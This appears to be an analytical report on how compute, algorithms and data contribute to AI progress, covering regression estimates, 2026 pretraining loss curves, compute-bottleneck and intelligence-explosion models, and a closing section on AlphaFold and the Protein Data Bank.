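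The date in this formula stands for everything that improved over time apart from the recorded compute, so it combines algorithms, data, and any post-training or longer reasoning that the compute figures leave out. The formula also assumes that better software reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues contradict. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to matter little inside AI companies, because they probably compare methods every few months, when their compute has hardly grown. It could matter more in a study that spans a decade, because compute grows much more in that time.

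### Dividing the credit

Compute and software often achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, which makes it unclear how to divide the credit. Analysts usually divide it using the Shapley value. To calculate each cause's share, they add the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and average its contribution across all the orders.

Suppose an old model scores 20% on a test. With more compute it would score 50%, with better software 30%, and with both 80%.

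| Order | Points credited to compute | Points credited to software |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30 | 30 |
| Software first | 50 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

Compute therefore gets two-thirds of the 60-point gain. With three causes, the analyst averages over six possible orders. If the effects add up, as the logarithms of compute and software gains do in effective compute, the order doesn't matter and the Shapley values equal the ordinary shares. If the causes interact, splitting their joint effect equally is a convention that no experiment could prove wrong.

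### Estimates up to 2024

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu applied the regression method to ImageNet, a test in which models identify the main object in a photograph. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold drop each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4 to 25 months, equivalent to annual drops of 8-fold to 1.4-fold. Using Shapley values, they estimated that better algorithms contributed roughly as much to progress as extra compute.

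Two years later, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar rate for language models. The compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. The common rule of thumb that software improves about threefold a year comes from this estimate. Compute had grown even faster, and the researchers attributed 60% to 95% of the performance gains to it, depending on which models they compared.

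### Higher estimates and a possible bias

Later estimates of software progress based on benchmarks have been higher than those based on text prediction. Ho and colleagues used the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they had calculated without using compute or release dates. Their estimate was higher than the earlier one, though they considered the two broadly consistent. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a much higher rate. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

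Parker Whitfill (2025) raised a more basic problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers choose how much compute to give a model partly based on the quality of their algorithms, which outsiders cannot observe, so the regression mixes the effect of compute with the effect of better algorithms.

To see how large the error can be, suppose software improves 3-fold a year and compute grows 5-fold. Each year, some developers use a secret method that makes training twice as efficient, and they give those models ten times as much compute as other models get. A researcher who doesn't know about the method sees a 20-fold difference in effective compute and attributes all of it to the 10-fold difference in compute. The regression then overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates the yearly improvement in software. If developers instead use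 extra compute to make up for methods that are half as efficient, the regression underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates the improvement in software.

| How developers choose their compute | Estimated software progress per year (true rate 3×) |
|---|---|
| More compute for better methods | 1.6× |
| No connection with the quality of methods | 3.0× |
| More compute to make up for worse methods | 9.6× |

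A larger sample would not remove this bias. Experiments can remove it, because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets, but few people can afford to run them at the scale of frontier models.

### Results from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

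ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + βc × log(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The left side is the log-odds of y, which keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%. C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The term δ depends on the release period and captures software progress shared by all developers. The term ν depends on the developer and captures private techniques, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε is what remains for an individual model.

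Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. Shared software progress between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (beginning in July 2024) was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, close to the 2024 estimate.

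A Shapley analysis of the differences between models gave compute 32% of the credit across the whole sample and 45% among major developers. Shared progress got only 3% to 10%, depending on the sample, but it may still have been fast. An improvement that every developer adopts raises all the models of a period together, so it explains little of how they differ.

Private techniques explained 14% to 34% of the differences. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of a company's technique, so Microsoft's figure may be due in large part to the synthetic data behind its Phi models. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjustments for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

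### Compute at the frontier

For the best models, compute mattered most. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. Over the same time, the training compute of the top models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000. Comparing this with the 7.5-fold gain from shared software gives compute's share of the growth:

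ln(5,000) / (ln(5,000) + ln(7.5)) = 8.52 / (8.52 + 2.01) = 81%

Mertens and colleagues calculate that compute alone could explain the whole improvement at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. They got similar results with a set of hard mathematics problems, where compute's share for the top model was 73% to 75% and shared software progress was 11-fold.

But the factor of 5,000 is probably too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A run 5,000 times as large would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's assumed chip counts and training times for GPT-4.5 give only 1 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, if the chips averaged 40% of peak speed. Llama 2 is also a low starting point, because the larger and more capable GPT-4 came out four months earlier. The table repeats the calculation with a middle estimate of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP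 for GPT-4.5.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Figure from Mertens and colleagues | 5,000× | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | 300× | 74% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 12× | 55% |

Compute contributed more than shared software in every row, but when the comparison starts from GPT-4, its lead is small.

### Why a fixed score gives the opposite answer

Mertens and colleagues found that software mattered much more below the frontier. They looked for the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for lucky guesses. A model first reached that score in January 2023. By the end of the sample, major developers could reach it with a fiftieth of the compute, and the smaller model scored slightly higher, at 18.0% against 16.6%. With small developers included, the compute needed fell 8,000-fold.

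If those falls took the full 2.2 years to March 2025, they amount to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The second figure matches Scher's. The next table shows what each rate would imply for the frontier if training compute grew 5-fold a year.

| Source of the software estimate | Software progress per year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, text prediction | 2.8× | 61% |
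| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.5× | 56% |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model from a major developer | 6× | 47% |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model from any developer | 60× | 28% |

The lower two rows are poor guides to progress at the frontier because they hold the score fixed. A developer can use better software to build the same model with less compute, or to build a better model with the same compute or more. Frontier developers do the second and add chips as well, so much of their progress comes from compute. A fixed-score comparison excludes the gains from that extra compute, so all the change it measures is software progress by definition.

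Tracking only the record-setting models also overstates a typical developer's progress. If efficiency varies as widely as Mertens and colleagues found, the best of 50 models would usually be about five times as efficient as the best of 5, even if nobody had learned anything new. Far more developers were releasing small models in 2025 than in early 2023. Many of those 2025 models were also trained using stronger models that did not exist when the first model passed 15%.

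### Models released after March 2025

The sample ends just as reinforcement learning was becoming a large part of training. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Calculating compute as 6ND leaves out reinforcement learning, the compute a model uses to reason before it answers, and the compute of any teacher model. If the sample had included many reasoning models, their extra ability would have appeared in the equation as software progress or as a company's private technique.

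Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how much this omission matters. Progress sped up in 2024 on three of four measures, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth allowed only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models.

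The models of 2026 do not fit well with Mertens and colleagues' conclusion that frontier progress might slow if compute grew more slowly. Anthropic says most of its Claude models from that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and GPT-4.5 probably took more. Extra training compute therefore can't explain why those Claude models are better than GPT-4.5. Compute may still have contributed indirectly, through experiments, synthetic data and teacher models.

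### Separating data from algorithms

None of these regressions can separate the contribution of data to software progress from that of algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) did this experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, beginning with GPT-2's, and a public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and texts, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

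With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of improvements in model recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for 66% of the combined gain. The two effects were nearly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. Dataset size probably mattered little, because a run with this budget needs about 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and even the 2019 dataset had about 9 billion. Better selection and cleaning more likely explain the gain from data.

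This is the best experimental support for Millidge's argument that data explains most software progress, but Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text wastes a larger share of it. Many algorithmic inventions save little compute in small runs and are mainly useful for making very large runs possible, by keeping training stable or saving memory. The experiments also include no synthetic data, which frontier developers use heavily.

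The combined gain was about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of 3-fold. Such a shortfall would be expected if the most important algorithms save more compute at larger scales. If software gains at the frontier nevertheless split between data and algorithms in the same proportions, with compute growing 5-fold a year and software 3-fold, compute would account for 59% of the growth in effective compute, data for 27% and algorithms for 14%. The figure for compute is much firmer than the other two.

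### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. By their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before February and about 17% a year afterwards.

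Because there are so few models, the size of the change depends on how one draws the lines. METR estimates it at 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Scaling laws imply that the loss should fall more slowly over time, not faster. If it follows L − E = K/C^s, and effective pretraining compute grows by a factor g each year, then

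yearly fall in loss = s × (L − E) × ln(g)

As the loss approaches its floor E, the same growth in effective compute reduces it by less. So for the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, ln(g), the log of the growth factor, must have become at least 7.1 times as large. Whether that is believable depends on how fast OpenAI's effective pretraining compute was growing before.

| Yearly growth before 2026 | Growth needed for a 4-fold faster fall | Growth needed for a 7.1-fold faster fall |
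|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5× | 18× |
| 2× | 16× | 137× |
| 15× | 51,000× | 220 million× |

No plausible speed-up could explain the data if OpenAI had been increasing its effective compute for pretraining 15-fold a year, the rate implied by 5-fold growth in compute and 3-fold software progress. If effective compute for pretraining had barely grown, ordinary frontier growth would be almost enough to explain the data.

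### Possible causes of the acceleration

Pretraining at OpenAI seems to have barely improved. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5 in 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that delayed scaling should therefore be the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it solved the problem, it could use all of this at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. The largest training runs take an estimated three to four months, so there was time for another, larger run before GPT-6.2 Astra. The pseudonymous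 author does not claim that this is certainly what happened.

AI-assisted research may also have contributed. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a doubling in pace to AI, and more reinforcement learning cannot explain a fall in pretraining loss. But OpenAI's chief scientist seems to think the main effect of AI assistance will come after 2026. Lorica reports that he expects a burst of discoveries in training methods, with AI contributing, as early as 2027.

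Better training data could also have lowered the loss, but the choice of test makes this hard to judge. OpenAI measured the loss on code, so a model trained on more code would do better even if it had improved less at predicting other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of an unglamorous choice that still brings gains. This explanation overlaps with the previous one, since AI agents can compare many data mixtures in small runs.

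The bend in the curve might be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this, but doubts it himself. He also reports that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, the loss per token would rise by about 5%, or 0.045, which would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. The tokeniser changed in 2024, so it could not have caused a fall in 2026, but it could make the earlier years look flatter than they were.

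Delayed scaling has the most support because it explains both the flat years and the steep fall. Testing it properly requires knowing each model's training compute. Raschka asks for the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. There, models that used more compute but stayed on the old curve would indicate scaling, while models below the curve would indicate better software.

### Anthropic's loss curve

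Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, covering models from the first Claude to its most capable internal model. According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

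Delayed scaling would explain why Anthropic, which had not paused, sped up less than OpenAI, but not why it sped up at all. Something that affected both companies, such as AI assistance or a larger supply of chips, may also have contributed to OpenAI's recovery.

### What the loss leaves out

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a change of pace at that time, although one would expect benchmark scores to accelerate if pretraining improved so much faster. OpenAI's older models, which Kaplan cited in arguing against a limit on loss alone, may show why loss and benchmark scores can diverge. The table combines the losses listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

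| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and gained 10 points. At that rate, pretraining alone would have had to lower the loss by about 0.06 to match o3, which would have taken nearly three years at OpenAI's earlier pace. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

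Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that a model's score depends on both the quality of its pretraining and how well it uses extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Neither index limits output length, so the second ability counts fully toward the score. OpenAI's models improved in these two respects at different times. In 2024 and 2025, better use of tokens could raise scores while the loss stayed flat. In 2026, better pretraining could have become the source of growth without changing the overall pace.

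If that is right, the index can rise steadily even while the causes of the rise change greatly, and a share calculated for one period may be wrong for the next. Testing old and new models with the same small output limit would help check the idea. Scores under that limit should have risen slowly while reasoning models were improving, then faster from early 2026.

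## How the drivers limit and strengthen one another

If compute stopped growing while software kept improving, the effect on AI progress would depend on how far one driver can make up for a shortage of another. The share of past progress that came from compute does not measure this. Researchers have studied the question mostly for AI research itself, where AI may soon supply much more labour than people do, while the supply of chips for experiments grows more slowly.

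### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, like gas and solar power on an electricity grid. They are complements if each needs the other, like buses and drivers. A standard economic formula covers both cases:

Y = (0.5K^p + 0.5L^p)^(1/p)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the resulting pace of progress. Each equals 1 at its present level. The number p measures how easily one input can replace the other. If p is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and if p is far below zero, the scarcer input alone determines the pace. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5, which Cotra used to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become.

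Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while experiment compute stays the same. If p = 0.5, the sum in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16 = 2.08, and squaring it gives a pace of 4.3. If p = −1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and the pace is 1/0.55, or 1.8. The table shows the pace for larger increases in labour.

| p | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
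| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |
| Close to 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The fastest and slowest cases differ by a factor of 2.4 with ten times the labour, and by a factor of 133 with a thousand times. The value of p therefore has little effect on a forecast of modest acceleration but almost entirely determines a forecast of extreme acceleration.

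The weights of 0.5, which assume that compute and labour are equally important today, also matter when p is negative. At p = −0.4, the limit is 5.7 with equal weights, 32 if compute has a weight of 0.25, and 2.1 if it has a weight of 0.75.

### Attempts to measure substitution

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, reports that economists' estimates of p for labour and capital range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, those values would cap AI software progress at about 2 to 100 times its present pace. One estimate for US manufacturing is about −0.4.

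Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute compute for labour, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − p), measures this response. Compute and labour are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

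Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute in total operations. At that elasticity, ten times the labour would make research 4.6 times as fast in the example above. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

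The results differ because the price of a computing operation fell steeply relative to salaries, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies shifted their spending from labour to compute throughout. If compute was getting cheaper, that shift suggests that compute and labour are substitutes, but if the experiments companies needed were getting more expensive, it suggests that they are complements.

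Both estimates are unreliable, especially the one based on near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute over time, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which may by itself push the elasticity towards zero.

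Forethought argues that p for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates for the wider economy. Economic studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, companies also reorganise their work to use whichever input is plentiful, and AI researchers might do so within weeks.

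More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought answers that this number has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. However, if many algorithmic gains grow with scale, larger training runs may have kept measured progress high even as these experiments became rarer. The range of −0.2 to 0 rests mainly on Davidson's judgement that a limit below 10 times the present pace is implausible, which he formed partly through conversations with AI researchers.

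### Returns to research

Sustained acceleration also requires that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. The returns to research are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so they are 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. With returns of 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work, so it takes the same time as the last one. With returns above 1, it takes less than twice as much work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. With returns below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table shows the case where the first doubling takes 12 months and the AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

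| Returns to research | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 24 | 57 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The threshold of 1 applies only if a shortage of experiments does not hold researchers back. If p is close to 0 and the weights are equal, doubling labour raises research effort only 1.41-fold, so the returns must exceed 2. Whitfill and Wu show that if p is negative, fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this exception implausible because, if it held, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

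*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the returns and adds one for the efficiency of running models.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
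| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the data do not show whether progress would accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also considers limits on the compute available for experiments. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, the effective returns fall to a third. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models would then be 0.63.

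Tadepalli argues that AI progress will accelerate only if AI's efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do both improve fast enough. If AI became very cheap to run but could do only some of these tasks, the speed at which people did the rest would limit progress. If it could do every task but became no cheaper to run, companies would spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff growing 2.4-fold. The estimate for the range of tasks is 3.45, based on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. Both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The share was 0% among the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the 20% with the fastest. The model also leaves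 out limits on training and experiment compute.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

People still do much of AI research, so the strength of the feedback also depends on how much a better model helps them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how far one improvement in AI leads to the next in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They calculate from Epoch AI's data that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

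With these figures, each extra point must raise research effort by about 15% to produce another full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so each point produces only about 0.6 of another.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research effort rises by less than staff productivity because experiments also need compute. But the benefit of each extra point seems to be growing. Anthropic staff have since informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, though with newer models that also score higher. METR (2026) calls the calibration a loose first draft and says a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. Better models also earn revenue that pays for more chips and data, which strengthens the feedback, but more slowly.

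Spending more on AI agents that do research may quickly stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per attempt. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

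Software may be improving faster than the assumed threefold a year. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. If research effort still triples each year, the returns to research are ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require each extra point on the index to raise research effort by only 7%, less than the observed 9%. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

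Accounting for gains that depend on scale lowers the estimate again. Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute grew but 155-fold when training runs were fixed at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, fixing compute removes about half of the progress. Applying the same reduction to Ho's tenfold rate brings the returns back from 2.1 to about 1.1, and the required effect per point back to about 15%. The two corrections might not fully cancel, because much of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to the Transformer, and improvements in data may depend less on scale.

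Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how compute could block further progress:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability equals the lower of two numbers, the quality of the algorithms and the amount of training compute. If compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows. Under this assumption, an AI system that discovered far better algorithms would need more chips before it could benefit from them.

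Progress has depended on scale in the past, but that may change if compute stops growing. Companies had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute while they were expanding their training runs every year. Forethought adds that larger training runs may allow kinds of improvement that nobody has explored, so an acceleration that began with more compute might go further than past data would lead us to expect.

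Ho concludes that compute bottlenecks will probably be strong, but still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In a 2025 analysis, Davidson put the chance of a similar outcome without extra hardware at 10% to 40%. The two disagree less than their opposite emphases suggest.

### Davidson's assessment after the METR report

In November 2026, Davidson used METR's findings at Anthropic to reassess the three stages of the feedback loop: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

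Davidson now thinks better AI adds much more labour than previously expected. According to METR, quality-adjusted research labour rose quickly while scores on the capability index gained only about two years' worth of normal progress. This conclusion depends on METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration.

The evidence changed Davidson's view of the link from labour to total effort only slightly, because it counts against only the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck. In the formula above, with equal weights, a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress would rule out values of p below about −0.75, but not the manufacturing estimate of −0.4, which allows a speed-up of up to 5.7-fold. Even this assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend. Davidson's earlier draft said that the findings ruled out strong bottlenecks, but the final version dropped that claim.

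Davidson also thinks research effort produces somewhat more progress than expected, because factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour should raise this estimate further, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely but says it "could still go either way".

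### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

The parts of research that AI does not speed up limit overall progress, just as they limit a single researcher. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others. This would cause growth spurts that end unless AI also begins to improve the parts it helped less.

They also distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve AI from the broad ones needed across the economy. AI can test an algorithm quickly and automatically, so progress in its research skills could accelerate while a shortage of data holds back its other skills. More chips and better algorithms cannot fully replace data that nobody has collected.

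### Models that combine the drivers

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model starts by estimating the effective compute that AI would need to do all cognitive work. It also covers compute spending, hardware and software research, and the wider economy. In the model, AI speeds up both kinds of research and raises economic output as it takes over tasks, and investment grows faster once the value of AI becomes obvious. Davidson's central forecast was about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Slower growth in compute would delay the start of this period and lengthen it.

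Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, also covers compute, research and the wider economy, but it calculates investment instead of taking it from a forecast. It calculates the spending that would benefit people most over time, which can be much more than companies actually spend. Tadepalli reports that GATE uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, equivalent to p = −0.64. Tasks that AI cannot do therefore limit the value of the tasks it can do. A limit on compute would delay automation and the resulting economic growth.

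*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) focuses on AI companies. It combines training compute, experiment compute, human researchers and AI labour, taking the growth of compute and staff from separate forecasts. In the model, AI first automates coding, then the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and may then set off an intelligence explosion. Slower compute growth delays each step, unless automation has already gone far enough for software progress to sustain itself.

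The model's main milestone is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A simplified version of the model that METR published in February had only eight parameters and predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

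None of the three models treats data as a separate limit or includes government policy directly. A user can represent a data shortage by raising the compute needed for a milestone, and export controls by slowing the growth of compute. Neither adjustment represents a field where the necessary data do not exist.

The effect of slower compute growth depends heavily on whether software progress slows too. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would take under three assumptions.

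| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5-fold and software 3-fold | 15× | 2.6 |
| Compute growth falls to 2-fold, software stays at 3-fold | 6× | 3.9 |
| Compute growth falls to 2-fold, software slows in proportion | 3.2× | 5.9 |

If compute growth fell to 2-fold a year, software would have to improve 7.5-fold a year to keep effective compute growing 15-fold. AI researchers might achieve that if they can replace experiments with better ideas. In a 2025 model, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assumed instead that software progress depends on spending on compute. Using OpenAI's compute projections, they found that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks seven years later than if the past trend continued.

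## Protein structure data and AlphaFold

In much of biology, the data needed to train a model do not exist until someone measures them in a laboratory. Protein structures were an exception, because by 2018 scientists had spent almost fifty years adding measured structures to a public archive. DeepMind used these structures to train AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted most of the structures in a blind test almost as accurately as an experiment could. Training took little compute by the standards of language models, but the data would have cost roughly $10 billion to replace.

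### Proteins, sequences and structures

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, such as digesting food, carrying oxygen and copying DNA. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Nearly all proteins are built from the same 20 kinds, so biologists can write a protein's sequence as a string of letters, typically a few hundred long. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein can do. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a particular protein.

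A protein's amino acid sequence usually determines its structure, but calculating the structure from the sequence is hard. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10^52 years to find its shape by trying possibilities at random, yet most simple proteins fold within seconds. Simulations of the forces between atoms had succeeded only for chains of up to about 80 amino acids.

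Measuring a single protein structure takes months to years of work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), though small proteins can take only days or weeks. About 83% of known structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers produce and purify the protein, grow crystals of it and work out where the atoms are from the way the crystals scatter X-rays. Some proteins never form usable crystals. Electron microscopy of frozen samples doesn't require crystals and now supplies a growing share of new structures.

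Web text, by contrast, already exists when AI developers want it, and copying it costs almost nothing. Protein sequences are more like web text than protein structures are, because biologists can read sequences cheaply from DNA and know billions of them.

### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) has collected measured structures since 1971. It held 10,000 by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, according to Berman and Burley's *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026) reports that the archive reached 250,441 structures in March 2026, and that scientists had submitted more than 20,000 during the previous year. Each year, therefore, the archive grows by 8% or 9%, while training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold.

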